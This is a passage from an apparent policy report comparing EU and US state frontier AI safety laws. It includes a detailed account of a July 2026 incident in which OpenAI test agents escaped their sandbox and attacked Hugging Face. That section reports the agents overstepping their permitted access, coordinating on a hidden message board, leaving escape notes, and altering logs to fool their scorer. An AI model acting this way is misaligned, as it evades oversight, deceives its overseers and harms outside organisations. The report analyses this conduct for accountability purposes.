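Following the code helps a developer in a dispute with the Commission but does not guarantee that the developer will win. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Such a presumption would require authorities to treat a company as compliant unless they could prove otherwise. Formal European standards can provide one, but a developer that follows the code can only use that as evidence. Under this form of co-regulation, developers write their own frameworks within limits set by the code, and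 a public authority enforces the duties in the Act.

### What the EU changed in July 2026

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Its longest delays apply to high-risk AI systems, which include uses such as recruitment and products such as medical devices. The start date for duties on the listed uses moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the delays to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

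Frontier developers now have some more flexibility but face a stronger supervisor. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a formal legal act, so the code remains optional. But the AI Office is now the sole enforcer for most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, which would include OpenAI's ChatGPT. National authorities still enforce the rules in some areas, including critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

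For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices during an inspection. It can also order the company to provide access to a system and explain how it works. If the company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

The amendments also let the AI Office make a company's commitments binding. A company under investigation can offer commitments to fix the problem, and the AI Office can either accept them in a formal decision and close the case or reject them as too weak. If the company breaks an accepted commitment, the AI Office can reopen the case and fine it. The original Act already gave the Commission a similar power over commitments to reduce systemic risk from models. A company could therefore offer the EU much the same text that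 it signed at the White House, but in the EU it would face a penalty for breaking it.

### Three state laws from one template

California, New York and Illinois all built their laws on the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text, amended to follow the template, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The table draws on the text of California's SB 53 in AGORA, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety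 Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties on 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Group revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one, follow it and review it yearly | Same | Same, from 2028 |
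| Report at each launch | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | Same | Same |
| Risks from internal use | Large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened | Same as New York |
| Incident with imminent danger to life | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | Same | Same |
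| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year for large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who handle serious safety risks | None in this law | Same staff as California, plus wider cover in the state's general law |
| Registration | None | Large developers, every two years | Large developers, every year |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

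The reporting deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, which are narrowly defined as any of four events: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; or, outside a test, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only the last can apply before anyone is hurt or a disaster occurs. This limit mattered in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

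In some cases, the reporting period also starts earlier in New York and Illinois than in California. The 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for a full investigation to confirm what happened. All three states exempt the reports from public records laws. The public will get annual summaries with the names removed, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

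**Registration.** New York and Illinois bar a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the scheme's running costs. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts. Registration differs from a licence in that no official decides whether the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. New York's new office can also write further reporting rules without the legislature's approval, which could make the state's law stricter over time.

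In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out the annual audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor must be able to see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The audit report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

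The Illinois audit has more legal protection than the Joint Commitment's, which has no published rule against conflicts of interest and does not require the company to release the findings. However, the Illinois audit starts a year later. It tests whether the developer complied with its framework and with other duties in the same part of the law, so an auditor could find that a developer had followed its framework exactly even if the framework allowed too much risk. The auditor may recommend better compliance procedures, but the developer does not have to adopt them.

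**Whistleblowers.** California protects employees who assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with directors every quarter. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower section, probably because the state's existing law may already apply, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With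 California*.

### What the legislators left out

Legislators in California and New York had considered much tougher rules. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to have safeguards in place before training a model and to be able to shut it down completely. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the later law omitted these requirements, along with annual audits and fines of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost, or 30 per cent for later violations. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement to hire outside evaluators back into SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text.

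New York's RAISE Act now mostly requires disclosure. The original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the removal of this ban perhaps the most significant change to the bill. The maximum fines also fell, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

Disclosure was easier to pass, and a published framework can change as testing improves. Legislators would have struggled to write a technical threshold, such as one for help with biological weapons, that would still make sense two years later. Published frameworks also let officials and researchers compare companies' approaches. But without the ban on unreasonable risk, New York cannot use the act to object to a framework that is clear and public but too permissive.

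### How the law enforces a company's own rules

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the other two states copied the wording. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from internal use. Phillips-Robins and Singer write that companies can choose their methods and standards but must then follow them.

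Suppose a developer commits in its framework to add specified filters before releasing any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. If it releases such a model without the filters, California's Attorney General can sue. A second developer that sets its threshold at substantial help to a trained scientist can release the same model without filters and comply with the same law. A third might promise only to "consider appropriate safeguards", and that promise would be very hard to break.

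This is still an improvement on a voluntary promise. A large developer must now have a framework. It can no longer miss its own deadline for publishing one without risk, as xAI did in 2025. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how far a large developer follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state therefore doesn't have to show that a lie about weapons testing influenced someone's decision to buy a chatbot, which was one of the obstacles to using consumer protection law.

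Neither law requires any specific test, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Writing a demanding framework exposes a developer to more legal risk than writing a vague one, so the laws may discourage the precise promises most useful to outsiders. Competition for customers or staff who care about safety could encourage such promises, but the laws themselves do not reward a stricter threshold.

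Companies are also the first to interpret their own frameworks. In February 2026 *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required certain safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex because of the model's hacking ability, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards applied only if a model also had a high degree of autonomy, and that this one did not. A court could settle such a dispute, but it would have to interpret a document that the company had written and could rewrite.

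SB 53 does little to stop a company from weakening its framework. It was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind, and nothing in it would have prevented the change. A developer has 30 days to publish and justify a weaker framework, and the text does not make clear which version the developer must follow in the meantime.

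All frontier developers have to publish launch reports and notify the state of incidents, but the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers. A start-up with an extremely capable model and $400 million in revenue would not be fined for ignoring these duties. In its findings, California's legislature accepted that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation might then be needed.

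None of the three laws expressly gives authorities the power to stop a release. If a developer disclosed that its new model might escape human control and that it intended to release the model anyway, the developer might still comply with every reporting duty. The EU could order the developer to withdraw the model. In the American states, the Attorney General would have to find a breach of the framework, a false statement or another law to rely on.

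The laws also do not regulate the speed of development. On 3 September 2026 Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called on developers to negotiate a framework for pacing their work, with independent verification. The five signatories, who had sponsored the laws in New York, Illinois and California, did not want the agreement to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. The sponsors had thus returned to asking for a voluntary agreement, which in Gan's model would not hold without enforcement.

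### How voluntary guidance can become binding

The state laws can also turn soft law into hard law less directly. California and New York can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least equivalent to their own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead of the state's reporting rules. If it does so and fails to meet that standard, it breaks state law, even if the federal document was only guidance.

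Illinois has a similar arrangement for its whole act, but the federal standard must also require independent audits at least as strict as its own. A federal agency could use these provisions to create one set of reports for the entire country without new legislation from Congress, which would partly answer the complaint about inconsistent state rules. This would work only if the states accepted the federal standard, and a separate federal law could still override the state laws.

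### Are the fines large enough?

The state penalties are tiny relative to a big developer's revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, or more than $3 million every five minutes. The table compares the maximum fines for companies of three sizes.

| Annual revenue | California, each violation | New York or Illinois, each later violation | EU duties on models |
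| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $1 million (0.1%) | $3 million (0.3%) | $30 million (3%) |
| $10 billion | $1 million (0.01%) | $3 million (0.03%) | $300 million (3%) |
| $100 billion | $1 million (0.001%) | $3 million (0.003%) | $3 billion (3%) |

A company's total revenue overstates what it loses by obeying the law, because a safety test delays only one product. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion that expects a new model to add 10 per cent to that would lose about $2.7 million in sales for each day of delay. If its framework requires a 30-day test, skipping the test would bring in about $82 million.

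A $3 million fine would cancel roughly one day of that gain, even if the company were certain to be caught. In the compliance condition, C ≤ p × F + L, other losses (L) would have to make up the remaining $79 million. One omission might break the law in all three states, but the combined maximum fine for a repeat offender is $7 million, less than three days of the gain.

The EU's maximum fine of $300 million could be enough to make running the test the better choice, if the company thought its chance of paying that fine was above about 27 per cent. With a one-in-ten chance, the expected fine would be only $30 million, and the company would again need some other reason to comply. The Commission also has to keep its fines proportionate, so the fine for a first offence might be far below the maximum.

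These figures are illustrative and could understate the strength of the state laws. The statutes do not explain how to count violations, so penalties for repeated missing reports or false statements could add up. A court's finding that a developer broke its own safety rules could also drive away customers or help an injured person sue. The small fines probably work best for duties that cost little, such as publishing a framework on time, but they are a weak deterrent when compliance would delay a major release.

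When a duty is expensive to meet, the chance of detection matters as much to compliance as the fine. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the states have the capacity and expertise to enforce these laws. They note that neither California nor New York has set out how officials should analyse the reports they receive. A quarterly summary of a company's internal risks is of limited use if nobody at the state agency can tell when something is missing. Illinois's auditors could help with this from 2028. New York and Illinois will also charge developers fees to cover the running of the states' schemes, which could pay for some of the staff needed.

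### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines. The duties are broader than California's in some respects, but the fine is negligible for a frontier developer.

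China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion has to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. This gives Chinese officials more control over a public launch than California's officials have. The rules focus heavily on content, including political content. But they exempt research and development that is not offered to the public in China, so they do little about the risks of internal deployment.

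### Enforcement so far

There has been little time to enforce any of these laws. New York's and Illinois's have not yet taken effect. California's Attorney General has been able to sue since January 2026, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since August. The statutes and legal analyses discussed above mention no fine, lawsuit or formal finding against a frontier developer under SB 53 or the EU's model rules. This is only weak evidence that no enforcement has begun, because most of the analyses predate August and investigators often work in confidence. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI was a private group's accusation, not a regulator's finding.

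Authorities have moved faster under older laws. In January 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, California's Attorney General opened an investigation and ordered xAI to stop. The European Commission opened a case against X, the social network that hosts Grok, under the EU's law on online platforms. Neither authority needed a frontier AI law, because the harm was visible and the victims were identifiable.

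The European Union then added a specific ban to the AI Act, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems designed to make such images or child sexual abuse material, as well as general-purpose systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce them because the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A regulator can test for this failure by using the product. It is much harder to find out whether a developer skipped an internal test for biological weapons risk. The incident summary due from 1 January 2027 may provide the first evidence of how well California can do this.

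## What did the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident test?

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack it. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the state later said this event did not qualify. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from the two companies, the investigators OpenAI invited in, and the press.

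The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Companies had promised to do this kind of safety work, and in 2023 OpenAI agreed to check its models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and relied on keeping them off the internet. None of the eight White House commitments dealt with containing a model during a test.

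### From the first warning to the public statement

Early accounts got some dates slightly wrong. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, dated the escape to around 9 July and OpenAI's discovery of it to 18 or 19 July. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI said that the agents first accessed the internet in this episode on 8 July and that the alert that led to their discovery came on 19 July. Another agent got out by a different route on 9 July, which may explain the memo's date for the escape.

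| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
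| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security tool raises a new alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI names its models publicly |

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of source code. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

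The incident involved two models. The main one was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a federal review of models nearing launch would probably have missed it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than the public version. OpenAI released the public version on 9 July, a day after the agents got out.

### Eleven days without an alarm

OpenAI noticed the activity that exposed the agents 11 days after they first accessed the internet. It linked them to the attack after 12 days and said so publicly after 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack only three days after it ended.

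OpenAI also needed help from the victim, Hugging Face, to realize that both companies were investigating the same event. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

The legal reporting deadlines would have been easy to meet. The table counts from 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably involved, and assumes that each rule applied.

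| Rule | Time allowed | Last day to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July |
| California | 15 days | 4 August |

OpenAI's public statement came before all three dates. But the state deadlines start only when a developer becomes aware of a likely incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. None of these deadlines would have shortened the 11 days in which OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing.

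### Did the law require a report?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written soon after the attack, reviews the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack.

Theft of or tampering with a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The agents took credentials, code and some data from Hugging Face, but this category could not apply whatever they took, because nobody was physically hurt.

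The attack also caused far less harm than would count as a catastrophic risk. It injured no one, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited.

The loss of control category requires death or bodily injury, so break-ins alone would not meet it, no matter how many companies an agent broke into. The event otherwise seems to fit the category well, since the agents spent days doing things that OpenAI had tried to prevent.

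That leaves deception. This category has three conditions, and lawyers can argue about each of them.

A model must first use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had hidden anything, and using every available route to an answer is not necessarily deception. Better evidence came in August from METR and another research group, Redwood Research. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to the two groups, the agents had put nearly all their effort into convincing the test's automated scorer that their answers were legitimate, including a large project to alter the logs of their own actions. That makes deception much easier to argue, although OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program rather than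 the people responsible for safety.

The deception must also happen outside a test designed to produce it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the statute's wording better. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to make models deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

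The hardest condition is that the event must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena note that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential stakes, and that a break-in with no injuries falls far short of mass harm. There is still a reasonable case that the event met the condition. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if they could cause harm on the required scale. OpenAI itself called this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and warned businesses to expect more sophisticated attacks soon. Anyone who accepts that warning could conclude that the event revealed a materially higher risk and that OpenAI had to report it.

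The state disagreed and said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A court could still read the statute differently. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was strong, but by September he was saying that Newsom should have accepted the original draft, the vetoed SB 1047.

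The dispute also exposes a practical fault in the definition. A developer has to use facts that only it holds to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has risen, and it knows whether it must report only after deciding. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials need reports to answer those same questions.

The state might have learned very little even from a mandatory report. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the required contents as the date and nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, which OpenAI could have covered in a paragraph.

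### What OpenAI chose to disclose

OpenAI published far more than this minimum. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, admitted that it had reduced the models' safeguards and called the event unprecedented. It added details on 28 July, spoke at a security conference on 5 August and released its 37-page report on 26 August. It also reported the flaws to the maker of the software that the agents had exploited. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities.

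The first statement left out the warnings of May, June and early July. OpenAI acknowledged in August that some of these warnings could have led it to respond earlier. It also said the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

The press found some of this first. In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general quoted Reuters' reporting that an agent had left notes explaining how others could escape OpenAI's constraints. Reuters' sources also described earlier tests in which the monitoring systems had been disconnected. Two days after those reports, no law required OpenAI to confirm or deny them.

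OpenAI's initial account of the agents' motive, published in July, also needed correcting. It said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. This explanation is more worrying because it means the agents were trying to conceal their cheating. OpenAI had described its July findings as preliminary, so the error may have been innocent, but the public learned of it only because outsiders read the agents' records.

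Those outsiders received about 1,300 transcripts, and they identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board and 700 that took part in the attack. But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excludes the decision on 27 June to let the test continue and the response after the alert on 19 July. For both, the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account. Forlini also noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. Without them, it is hard to judge how far the prompt encouraged the behaviour.

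OpenAI's candour is weaker evidence for voluntary disclosure than it may appear. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, reported it to law enforcement and found traces that pointed to OpenAI, so staying silent would have been risky. The case cannot show what a developer would do if its victim never noticed the attack. One hint is that an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission in May, but the company did not tell the public until August.

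Other developers also disclosed incidents once the subject was in the news. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had broken out of test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta reported a similar event. Neither disclosure shows how often such incidents happen at companies that have not disclosed any.

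### Who could demand answers?

State attorneys general had broader powers than the new AI laws gave them. In a letter of 3 August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. They also asked the company to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it could control such tests. The letter was a request, but the attorneys general warned of court sanctions if OpenAI failed to preserve evidence.

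Alabama went further on 24 August with a subpoena under its consumer protection law. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes 16 demands, which include every document about the intrusion, the names of staff who had raised concerns about the safety of model testing, records of other unauthorised break-ins by OpenAI's agents, and evidence of everyone's losses. An SB 53 incident report would have covered almost none of this. The deadline was 14 September, according to Gizmodo.

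Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI is a good example of what an investigator can ask for, but consumer protection law is an awkward basis for it. Hugging Face was a bystander to the test, so the state may struggle to connect the attack to a statement that misled OpenAI's customers. The public has not seen what OpenAI produced in reply.

On 29 September, after the incident, the nonprofit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court, seeking an order to restrict the company's conduct, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The group relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims over unlawful or unfair business practices. It argues that OpenAI broke California's computer access law and that responding to the incident diverted the group's work and resources.

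Much of the case may depend on what OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the break-in knowingly or through "willful blindness". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the group's claim that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. The warnings in OpenAI's own report help LASST, but knowing that agents had misbehaved inside OpenAI's network is different from knowing that they would attack Hugging Face. California law also stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

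If the case goes ahead, LASST could obtain internal documents through court procedures. But a lawsuit is a slow way to learn about a safety failure, and it requires someone willing and legally able to sue.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even when it harms nobody. They also want reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or that expose a safety or security failure. They argue that the law can reasonably require reports for many more events because the current reports are so short.

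The July timeline provides a test of this proposal. If the alert of 27 June had counted as a reportable event, the state would have received a report by 30 June under a 72-hour deadline, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived on 12 July, when the attack was already under way. A wider definition would have been of little use without a shorter deadline.

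Even an early report might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's staff had the facts on 27 June and decided the test could continue. A state official with a one-paragraph summary would have needed legal authority and considerable expertise to overrule them. This is why Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have investigative powers and the authority to update the reporting rules as they learn which details matter.

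Too broad a definition would cover far more cases than a small state office could investigate one by one. Lotz cites reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of problematic behaviour by AI agents. Arnold and Llerena suggest regular combined reports for less urgent events, and a brief first notice followed by a fuller account for serious ones. They also warn that a developer may look less carefully for problems if it has to report everything it finds. They therefore propose minimum standards for the assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting problems by not looking for them.

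### Covering models that never leave the company

SB 53 requires summaries of internal risk assessments every quarter, and these can easily miss an incident that went from an alert to a break-in within two weeks. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict officials from sharing these assessments, even though the federal government may be better placed to act on them.

Covino and colleagues propose a common standard for reporting the risks of internal models, and rules on what an incident report must contain, who receives it and when. They would also extend the voluntary federal review in Executive Order 14409 so that it applies when a company starts using a model internally. In the meantime, they suggest that Congress ask each developer how often its agents exceeded their permissions in the past year, and how many of those events it disclosed. The answers would help show whether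 the July attack was unusual.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California for a narrower change, which would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Hugging Face's chief executive had called 18 days earlier for mandatory disclosure of such attacks. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that the proposal might also help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors.

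That suspicion does not make OpenAI's proposal wrong, but the proposal's definition of a serious incident has a gap. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify. The takeover of an internal OpenAI system might not, because no other organisation's security was at stake. Staff discovered the takeover on 5 July, six days before the attack, and that discovery was the clearest warning OpenAI had. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of developers' own systems, but its definition would still leave out some of the most useful early signs.

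### California's next version

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules, and the resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes proposals to expand incident reporting and require independent testing during training and development as well as deployment. Developers would need a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

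The July events support the case for a shutdown plan. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, but it did not stop all training and use of the research model until 25 July. It found and shut down another version on 29 July. But a state power to order a shutdown would have made no difference between 8 and 19 July, because nobody at OpenAI had yet raised the alarm. Such a power would depend on better detection and earlier reports.

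*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53, defends the law as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too quickly for detailed rules. It also calls for the government to receive enough information on serious incidents. SB 53 performed badly by that measure in July, because its reporting duty did not cover one of the most informative events of its first year. The November recommendations would address much of this gap, but they do not yet bind any developer. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so a new governor will have to decide how far to pursue them.

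## What can go wrong with binding rules?

California's November recommendations would add new duties to SB 53. Critics expect such laws to become outdated, burden small companies and cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. Some of these objections apply to any binding rule, while others apply only to badly drafted ones, which legislators could fix. Several apply equally to voluntary commitments, so they are not reasons to prefer voluntary commitments to laws.

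### Do the rules go out of date too fast?

Legislatures move more slowly than AI developers. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, which summarises research on state AI bills from 2020 to 2025, reports a median of 10 months for a bill to become law. OpenAI had GPT-5.3-Codex on the market in February 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra seven months later.

Thresholds based on computing power are especially likely to become outdated. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers what would happen to the EU AI Act if developers stopped relying on ever larger training runs to improve their models. The Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations might then miss some of the most important models. For example, a company might get much better results from a modest model by letting it reason for longer before it answers, and that extra computing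 would not count as training.

The EU has already had to postpone the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, originally set for August 2026. *Making digital regulation work* warned in 2025 that a company needs 6 to 12 months to put a single technical standard into practice, and that about 35 standards were planned for the Act. Most would be ready only months before the duties were due to begin. The postponement came into force six days before the original date, when careful companies had presumably already paid to prepare.

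Better drafting can solve part of this problem. Legislators can keep technical details out of the statute, as California did by letting developers write and revise their own frameworks. But California's thresholds are still in the statute, and the department that reviews them can only recommend updates, according to the National Law Review. *SB 53 FAQs* describes an earlier version of the bill that would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer directly.

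In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws cover large developers instead of particular models. A company would then stay covered however it built its next model. The weakness is that a small company with a dangerous model could escape regulation.

The knowledge gap between companies and regulators is harder to fix. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) doubts that a compulsory safety test before release would work, because the risks are broad, people use models in many ways and the technology changes quickly. Koonin adds that even the builders do not fully understand their systems. This is a problem for self-regulation as well as for regulators, since a company cannot vouch for a model it does not understand.

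Koonin prefers a remedy modeled on bank supervision. Developers would keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and share them confidentially with a government body. Officials in regular contact with a company could learn from it without having to write a perfect test in advance.

Voluntary commitments also go out of date, as the 2023 White House commitments had by the time of the July 2026 incident. Companies can change their commitments faster than a legislature can amend a law, whether to update them or to weaken them.

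### What does compliance cost?

A small company may need much the same lawyers and paperwork as a large one to comply, but it has far less revenue to pay for them. How much this matters depends on the cost of compliance, and the best-known estimates of that cost come from a dispute over the EU AI Act.

*AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (Mueller, 2021) estimates that the act would cost a small or medium-sized business that uses a high-risk AI system up to €400,000. Mueller wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sympathetic to industry, and drew on a study that the research group CEPS helped carry out for the European Commission.

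CEPS objected to how Mueller used its numbers. The €31 billion total appeared to apply a 17 per cent compliance cost to all spending on AI. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the 17 per cent applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were a tenth of the total, and only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. If high-risk systems also account for a tenth of spending, the average cost is at most 1.7 per cent.

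The €400,000 figure seems to combine two of the study's estimates for a quality management system, a company's procedures for checking its own work. CEPS estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. A company that already had such a system would pay much less.

The official estimates may also have been too low. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, criticised the assumption that compliance staff cost €32 an hour, because AI developers and specialist lawyers earn far more. Mueller defended the higher figure in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). Commission staff replied there that most companies making AI systems already had quality management. Later research, including *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), still repeats the 17 per cent and €400,000 figures.

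Those estimates concern uses of AI such as recruitment, not the development of frontier models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is more relevant because it estimated the cost of meeting a strict draft of the EU's rules on general-purpose models, including the cost of extra testing by staff, an outside evaluation, documentation and quality management. The euro totals below are sums of its separate estimates.

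| Computing operations used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

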